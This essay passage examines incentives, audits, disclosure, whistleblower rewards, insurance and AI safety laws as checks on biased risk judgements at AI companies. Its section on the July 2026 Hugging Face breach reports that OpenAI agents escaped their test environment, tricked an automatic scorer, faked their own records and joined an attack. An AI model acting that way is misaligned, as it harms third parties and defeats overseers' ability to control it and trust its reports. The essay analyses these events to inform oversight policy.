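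The higher fee alone was probably not enough to make auditors measure properly. Proper measurements cost an auditor about $520 more than the usual shortcuts, while the average fee rose by only about $420. An auditor who cared only about money and expected no checks would have kept the extra fee and continued to use the shortcuts.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so its effect is easier to separate. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed factories declined during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other factories. The bonus probably made the reports more accurate, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump. The evidence that the checks had their own effect is weaker. Auditors whose work had recently been checked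 at a factory under the old rules became more accurate at such factories.

An Italian reform gives better evidence on random assignment. Until 2011, mayors chose the auditors who examined their towns' budgets. The national government then introduced random assignment as part of an austerity package. The rest of the package took effect at once, but each town switched to a random auditor only when its current auditor's term ended, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could therefore compare towns that had already switched with towns that hadn't.

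The towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. The effect was greatest where auditors had been most likely to favour the mayor, which suggests that independence was the cause. But it was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so random assignment can work less well if it sends an impartial auditor who knows too little. This would matter more for AI than for town budgets, since few people can test a frontier model well and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits, and higher taxes don't benefit everyone.

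Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the on-site repeat checks were still missing four years later, although the regulator's leaders had approved them in 2012. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". The 80% reduction in false reports came from the full package, so the statewide version may not work as well. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* describes new national rules that assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing any project in which they have a financial, professional or family interest.

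Because the Gujarat auditors were mostly lying, the experiment is weaker evidence about people who sincerely misjudge the evidence. Repeat checks should help with both problems, since a second measurement reveals an error whether or not the first person believed it. Removing the client's influence should help too, although negotiating agents on a fixed fee were still biased in their private valuations, when they had no client to please. Pollution also has a correct reading that another engineer can find. A second team could rerun an AI company's hacking test in much the same way, but no instrument can measure whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

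### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosure is much easier than replacing the people who make a judgement. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Disclosure leaves the interest in place and the judgement unchecked, so the person who receives the advice has to be careful.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure of conflicts of interest by having people guess how much money was in a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and got advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. In some pairs, the guesser knew how the adviser was paid.

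| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards an accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| Rewards a high guess, and the guesser doesn't know | About $20 | About $17 |
| Rewards a high guess, and the guesser knows | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical. They guessed about $6 below the advice when they knew about the conflict, compared with about $3 when they didn't. But the advisers had raised their figures by about $4, which more than cancelled the extra scepticism.

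The researchers give two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect others to discount it. They may also feel that once they have warned the guesser, any mistake is his own fault. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a follow-up by the same team, found support for both. It also found that disclosure backfires when people don't discount the advice enough, and that seeing unbiased advice alongside it helps them do so. In an AI company, reviewers who learn that a tester owns shares have little idea how much to adjust her estimate. A second estimate from someone without shares would give them a figure to check it against.

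Disclosure worked better in other experiments. The coin advisers dealt with strangers and faced no consequences for bad advice. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could punish the adviser. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose it, most avoided it so that they could say they had none. Disclosure can therefore remove a conflict, but only for people who are able to give up the interest behind it. A tester could perhaps sell her shares, but she would still want to meet her deadline.

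Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results disagree, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms sometimes reduce the harm done by disclosure. They doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. The objection is reasonable, although Cain has a reputational stake in the original finding. It also applies to the coin experiment, whose advisers could exaggerate knowingly. That experiment is weaker evidence about an engineer who believes her own optimistic report, because she has no deliberate exaggeration to increase.

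The evidence suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest is a poor substitute for acting on it. This doesn't justify secrecy, because a company can't assign an impartial reviewer unless it knows who has a conflict.

### Reminders and rewards for AI engineers

The experiment closest to an AI company's own work involved about 400 machine-learning engineers. About 80% were students on a machine-learning course, and the rest were freelancers with a median of about three years' experience. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked each engineer to write a program that predicted people's maths test scores from the kind of information in a job application. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

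The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One group received representative data about people and their scores. The other three received data from a skewed sample, the kind companies often use because it is easy to obtain. One of these three groups got no help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder plus a plain-language guide to correcting for skewed samples. The researchers also varied the rewards within every group. According to the plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered in advance, students faced one of two accuracy thresholds for passing the assignment and could earn one of two levels of extra credit.

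Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit arose because engineers with good data worked harder and responded more strongly to the rewards, since each extra hour of work improved their programs more. Paying AI testers for accurate forecasts may likewise achieve little while the tests are poor, because effort can't recover information that the tests never collected.

The reminder made the predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than by correcting their bias. Suppose, for illustration, that a group of people would really score 50, and different programs predict 45 on average, with a typical spread of 5 points around that average. Combining the bias and the spread gives a typical error of about 7.1 points. If a reminder cuts the spread to 2 points, the typical error falls to 5.4, but the average prediction is still 5 points too low. In a company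 where several layers of staff adjust a risk estimate in the same direction, most of the error comes from their shared bias, which a reminder of this kind would leave in place.

Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most who received it didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Detailed instructions are therefore a risky safeguard unless someone checks that people have applied them.

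Cowgill and colleagues also found that programs written by different men tended to make similar errors. Averaging predictions from a man's program and a woman's gave better results than averaging those from two men's programs, even though women's programs were no less biased. A second opinion is most useful when the second person's errors differ from the first's. Two engineers on the same launch team, with the same deadline and mostly the same data, would therefore check each other less well than one of them and an outsider would.

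The experiment provides only limited evidence about self-interest, because the bias came from the data and every engineer gained by being accurate. Nobody earned more for a convenient answer, as a tester might for passing a model. The failures were therefore mostly honest mistakes, and reminders did little to prevent even those. It is harder for a reminder to work when it must also overcome a bonus or a deadline, although nobody has tested this with AI engineers.

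### Paying people to report wrongdoing

Whistleblowers provide a check from inside the organisation. They often know more than any outside auditor, but reporting usually harms their own interests. A reward for reporting gives colleagues a reason to come forward, though it leaves the wrongdoer's incentive in place.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They credit employees with about 17% of the detections, auditors with 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with 7%. Employees, most of whom had no duty to look for fraud, exposed about as many cases as the auditors and the SEC combined.

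In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing important responsibilities as a result. Staff who saw this would have learned to keep quiet.

Rewards seem to make employees more willing to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, a whistleblower can receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The law covers much of the fraud in healthcare, because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. This comparison alone doesn't prove that rewards caused the difference, because healthcare differs in other ways and its staff may find fraud easier to see.

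Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, compared regions of the United States where appeals courts had interpreted the same law differently, which made rewards easier to win in some places than in others. Where the incentives became stronger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated those lawsuits for longer, and joined and settled a larger share of them. Those shares should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted weak or invented claims. This is good evidence that rewards can increase the number of reports without lowering their quality, at least where a court examines each claim before anyone is paid.

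A reward could still discourage people who would have reported out of conscience and don't want to look greedy. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo tested this in a laboratory experiment and found that money increased reporting without substantially weakening the other motives. However, their participants had far less to lose than an employee who risks a career by reporting.

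Rewards for whistleblowers work best against deliberate disregard, because an employee who finds that a manager has hidden a test result can report a specific act and produce the document. They are less useful when several people each interpret an unclear result a little too favourably, because nobody has broken a rule and a colleague who sees it happen may share their optimism. Repeat tests are more promising in such cases, since they don't depend on anyone noticing that something is wrong.

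The usual whistleblower reward, a share of the money recovered, also suits safety warnings poorly. Someone who stops a dangerous release before it causes any loss earns nothing, even though warnings are most useful at that stage. The reward would have to depend on something else, such as whether an independent reviewer confirms that the company withheld a result or skipped a required test.

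## Laws and outside checks on AI companies

An independent reviewer can confirm that a company skipped a required test only with access to the company's records. AI companies still mostly decide who gets access, for how long, and to what. Several laws and proposals would take some of these choices away. Some would show the evidence to someone who gains nothing from a release. Others would make a bad release more expensive, which does less to persuade a manager who sincerely believes her release is safe.

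### Who would audit an AI company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a detailed plan for third-party audits. Auditors would check a company's safety claims against information the public can't see, including the inner workings of its models, its training methods, records of its decisions and interviews with its staff.

That breadth would matter in the invented case of the hacking test. An auditor who only reran the test would get a score near 46% and might agree that the model was below the threshold. If the auditor could also talk to the engineer, they would learn that she distrusted the set-up.

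The plan has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. This limitation matters less for ordinary self-interest than for deliberate disregard, because people who believe their own favourable report have little reason to hide the evidence against it. A second-level audit could therefore catch much of their bias.

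Paying auditors is harder to get right. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. To stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, they propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. These rules would probably achieve less if companies still chose their auditors, since Gujarat's auditors pleased the factories that hired them despite strict rules on certification and rotation.

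The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full audit report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A separate body could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation.

Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and two work for a company that insures AI risks. Their employers could gain work or influence if audits became standard. They have also learned through these jobs what companies refuse to show outsiders.

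Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Its governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), and the annual audits begin in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the developer must retain the auditor, so the company chooses who audits it. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must pass conflict-of-interest screening, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that companies must show them unredacted documents. But no state body has an explicit right to read the unredacted audit report, according to DLA Piper (2026).

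The Illinois auditors will mainly check whether a company follows the law and its own safety framework, so a vague framework will make the audit easy to pass. The audit could still help an engineer whose manager wants to skip a test that the framework requires, because she can point out that an auditor will ask for the result.

California and New York both considered requiring audits of AI companies but dropped the idea. An earlier draft of California's bill required annual audits from 2030, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). New York removed its requirement after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

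### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

After the breach of July 2026, OpenAI voluntarily let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee investigate on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. Agents had successfully faked some entries in about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated.

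OpenAI gave the investigators more access over time. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records selected by keyword search. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice, for six days in total, and the collection grew to about 1,300 records. They also questioned nine of its researchers. But they couldn't run the model that had done most of the hacking, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no fee, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing time on its models.

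OpenAI also set the dates. Press reports, including Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), gave the period as July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues write that the period officially began on June 26, but that almost all the records they read were from July 7 or later.

The more important restriction was on the questions. The two sides agreed on seven, all about the agents or the test: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself encouraged the misbehaviour. The investigators could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, how well it had investigated or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

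The alert of June 27 therefore fell within the agreed dates, but the agreed questions did not cover it. No outside investigator has published an account of why the on-call staff let the test continue, a decision that a deadline could have influenced. The causes of the agents' behaviour in training were also out of scope. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's own report found that the company had sometimes rewarded agents in training for exploiting their environment. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing such an awkward finding, but outsiders could not check whether the explanation was complete.

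There were innocent reasons for a narrow investigation. Three people couldn't have reviewed everything in six days, and OpenAI was still working out what had happened. Six of the seven questions also resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, so OpenAI did not simply impose them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after OpenAI commented on them.

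In a footnote, they write that they were aware their work might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. No fee was at stake, but they still had an interest to protect, because METR depends on good relations with the companies it studies. An auditor with a legal right of entry could be blunter. The footnote is commendably frank, but, as is usual with disclosures, readers can't tell how much the concern changed the report.

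### The laws in December 2026

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers can already register with the state, and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

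| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Incident duties in force for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | Developers report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours | Companies report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" |
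| Internal models | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments | Large developers send summaries, normally every three months | Duties begin when a company places a model on the market |
| Whistleblowers | Protects some employees, who can sue over retaliation | No provisions | Extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act |

Both American laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An engineer who wants to run a test that the framework requires can tell her manager that skipping it would break the law, which is a stronger argument than company policy. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a fine of up to $1 million for a company that breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for later violations. If following the framework would cause a delay costing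 $500 million, as in the earlier example, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of that. An amoral calculator would pay the fine, so the rule could work best on managers who would never knowingly break a law and might well comply even if the fine were small.

Penalties for breaking a promise also give companies a reason to promise less. Under the RAISE Act, a company can weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

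One clause of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The second condition makes the clause especially useful against motivated reasoning. A manager who has talked herself into a reassuring conclusion acts in good faith, but that alone doesn't protect her company. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to check a summary against its footnotes before anybody publishes it.

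The state's new office will also not depend on any single developer's goodwill. All large developers must contribute to its running costs, and none of them can switch to a different office the way a factory in Gujarat could switch auditors.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. New York counts four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model, or tampering with it, that leads to death or injury
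- a catastrophe, meaning that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the last of these covers a near miss, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception.

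In California's first major case, the state said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's definition might have covered the breach, because some agents faked parts of their own records, but only if this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, and an incident manager who would rather not file a report could sincerely conclude that the faked records didn't show such a risk.

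New York's 72-hour reporting period limits this problem to some extent, because it begins when the company learns facts that would justify a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its staff have not yet reached that belief. A lower threshold would help more, because staff would have less to interpret. If companies had to report every case in which an agent left its test environment without permission, the on-call team would only need to know whether that had happened.

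*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach reflected in SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting the government check their claims. It calls the law a first step and says California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Three people who worked on the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports. People who study AI companies may also hope to work for one, though these moves are not evidence that the three slanted the report.

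OpenAI originally opposed California's SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack may have changed the company's mind. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation, and a stricter law would apply to its rivals too.

The whistleblower rules have a weakness similar to that of the incident rules. California protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The engineer with doubts about a 46% score could hardly claim to know of such a danger. She would have a stronger claim to protection if her manager had skipped a test that the framework required, because that would break the law regardless of how dangerous the model was.

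Lawmakers also narrowed California's whistleblower protections. An earlier draft covered any employee, but the final law covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester should qualify, but a product engineer who saw the same result might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises such late changes.

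Illinois goes further by requiring an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for the company's directors, according to DWT. The summaries could be valuable even if nobody had done anything wrong, because they give directors information that doesn't pass through the managers responsible for a launch. The European directive works through the laws of individual member states, so it may be of little use to an engineer who works in San Francisco.

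The state laws may not last in their present form. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Models that never reach the market

Most of these rules are strictest when a company releases a model, but the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was "not intended for release", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

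In Europe, the duty to report serious incidents and secure a model begins once the company has placed the model on the market, so The Next Web doubts that the duty applied to the prototype. It might have applied through a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release and which produced 122 of the 1,196 records in the main collection that the investigators studied. Whether a company must report an attack would then depend on which of its models were involved, even though the harm to the victim is the same.

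The American laws only partly cover models used internally. New York's act requires developers' safety frameworks to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. But a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. For internal use, the state receives confidential summaries of any risk assessments the company has made.

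Quarterly summaries are also slow. About six and a half weeks passed between the first sign that OpenAI's agents had escaped and their attack on Hugging Face, so both could have happened between two summaries.

Before a launch, people have to stop and write down their view of the risks. Internal use can begin with a few researchers and spread through the company without anyone clearly deciding to allow it. Nobody outside would notice a delay or a careless start, and every team that adopts the model gets its own work done faster. A good argument against full reviews at this stage is that companies build many prototypes and most never do anything dangerous. A rule could instead apply when an internal model gets internet access or begins to do a large share of the company's research. Brundage and colleagues would include internal deployment in their audits.

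### Liability and compulsory insurance

A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would need less supervision. Liability alone can't make a company do this, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. The company in the earlier example would accept a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage in order to earn $1 billion, because its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion.

Compulsory insurance would move more of the loss back to the company. Suppose it must buy $100 billion of cover before the release, at a price equal to the insurer's expected payout. The premium is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The insurance covers only a fifth of the damage, so the company still expects to lose $0.5 billion of its own value. The release now costs it $1.5 billion and earns it $1 billion, so even this partial cover leads it to hold the model back.

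Insurance can also deter people who sincerely underestimate the danger. If the company's managers put the risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, they would expect to lose only $0.05 billion of the company's value. But the insurer would still charge $1 billion, so the total cost would be slightly more than the release would earn. A fine for a future accident deters managers less if they think the accident is unlikely, but the insurer bases the premium on its own estimate, and the company pays it before the launch.

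Insurance discourages risky releases only if the insurer adjusts its price to the risk. The same company would hold back a model with a 10% chance of a $20 billion accident if it had to pay for the damage itself. With full insurance at a flat annual price, it would release the model because doing so would add nothing to its costs. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss.

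*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Insurers can make customers pay part of each loss, inspect their safety work, charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win business and have encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper or hide information. An AI insurer competing for a few very large customers would face the same temptation as a Chilean inspection station with a competitor nearby.

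Trout concludes that insurance works best for catastrophes that mainly hurt people other than the customers, because customers already punish companies for unreliable products. He proposes mandatory insurance for catastrophic risks only. Ideally, a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, would provide the cover. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company.

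A mutual insurer owned by AI companies would give them a financial reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. They also know better than an ordinary insurer what to look for. But they all believe the technology is worth building quickly, and if every member was too optimistic, the mutual would charge them all too little. No insurer has a record of AI catastrophes to base its prices on, either. A company might also expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, which would weaken its reason to be careful.

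Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from demand for AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research. His proposal for a single mutual would not obviously favour his employer over other insurers.

Even a well-priced insurance policy affects the company before it affects any one employee. An engineer doesn't pay the premium, and her manager's promotion may still depend on the launch date. Insurance would change their behaviour most directly if the insurer required particular tests as a condition of cover, because they would then have to run those tests before launch.

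### Profit caps and public-benefit charters

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to weaken the profit motive through their legal structure. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), examines three ways to do this and is sceptical of all of them: giving control to people with no financial stake, capping what owners can earn, and choosing a legal form that gives the public interest more weight.

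People with formal control of a company may lack practical power over it, because the company depends on investors for money, on large technology firms for computing power and on its founders for knowledge. Even directors who care only about the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he soon returned as chief executive.

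Disinterested directors may also know too little. Weiss distinguishes a conflict problem, in which managers put other goals ahead of safety, from a competence problem, in which they fail to see the danger. Replacing insiders with outsiders can reduce the first problem but worsen the second. The Italian towns that received randomly assigned auditors faced a similar trade-off.

A profit cap does little to restrain an investor who mainly wants something other than profit, such as early access to the technology or a large customer for its data centres. Weiss adds that a cap can make investors less willing to give up money now for a larger gain later, including from a reputation for safety. Suppose an investor can receive at most $100 million. A quick launch would bring $100 million for certain, while a slower and safer plan is equally likely to bring $60 million or $300 million. The slower plan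 is worth $180 million on average without the cap but only $80 million with it, so the capped investor prefers the quick launch.

The same cap can also discourage recklessness. If a risky launch is equally likely to bring $300 million or nothing, an investor without a cap would expect $150 million on average and might prefer the launch to a safe $100 million. With the cap, the risky launch is worth only $50 million on average to the investor. A cap therefore helps when the danger comes from gambling on a huge success, but it may hurt when safety is a long-term investment.

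Caps on employees' earnings are a more promising way to limit ordinary self-interest, because a tester who had reached the cap would gain nothing from a higher share price. But a cap would not remove her deadline, and companies can abandon caps that become inconvenient. OpenAI's original structure capped returns for both employees and investors, but in late 2024 the company announced plans to overhaul it.

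Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against society's. Weiss argues that this status changes less than it appears to, because the directors of an ordinary American company may already put safety first if they can plausibly say it serves shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely overrule them. The charter better protects cautious directors, but it doesn't make optimistic directors more cautious.

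Weiss also warns that unusual corporate structures may deter investors and skilled staff. His case is mostly legal and economic reasoning about two companies, so it can't show how either would have behaved with an ordinary structure. It suggests that regulators should look at who can actually stop a release, regardless of the charter's terms.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

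In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a federal law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

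The wait would help a well-meaning manager more than another report would. Because it would apply whatever the tests showed, she wouldn't have to persuade anyone that a model was dangerous or lose goodwill by objecting. Her rivals would face the same delay. The wait might have a modest effect on the overall pace of AI, since Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

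David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The concern is reasonable. If risk assessments and tests cost $20 million for each model, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. A wait that applies equally to every company also tends to keep the leader ahead.

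Exemptions for small companies would answer part of this objection. New York's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Some parts of Amodei's plan would also suit Anthropic better than others. The company had already promised outside evaluators access similar to its employees', so a law requiring this would burden it little and its rivals more. But a government that could block training could block Anthropic's too, so a desire for protection from competitors seems unlikely to be the only reason for that request.

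Sacks also has interests of his own, as a technology investor and an adviser to an administration that has ordered its agencies to challenge state AI laws. A proposal's merits don't depend on who makes it, but readers can use an author's interests to decide which details to check first. In Amodei's plan, one such detail is who decides whether a model is "much stronger" than the last. If a company's own staff measure this, a score just below the threshold would save the company up to 90 days.
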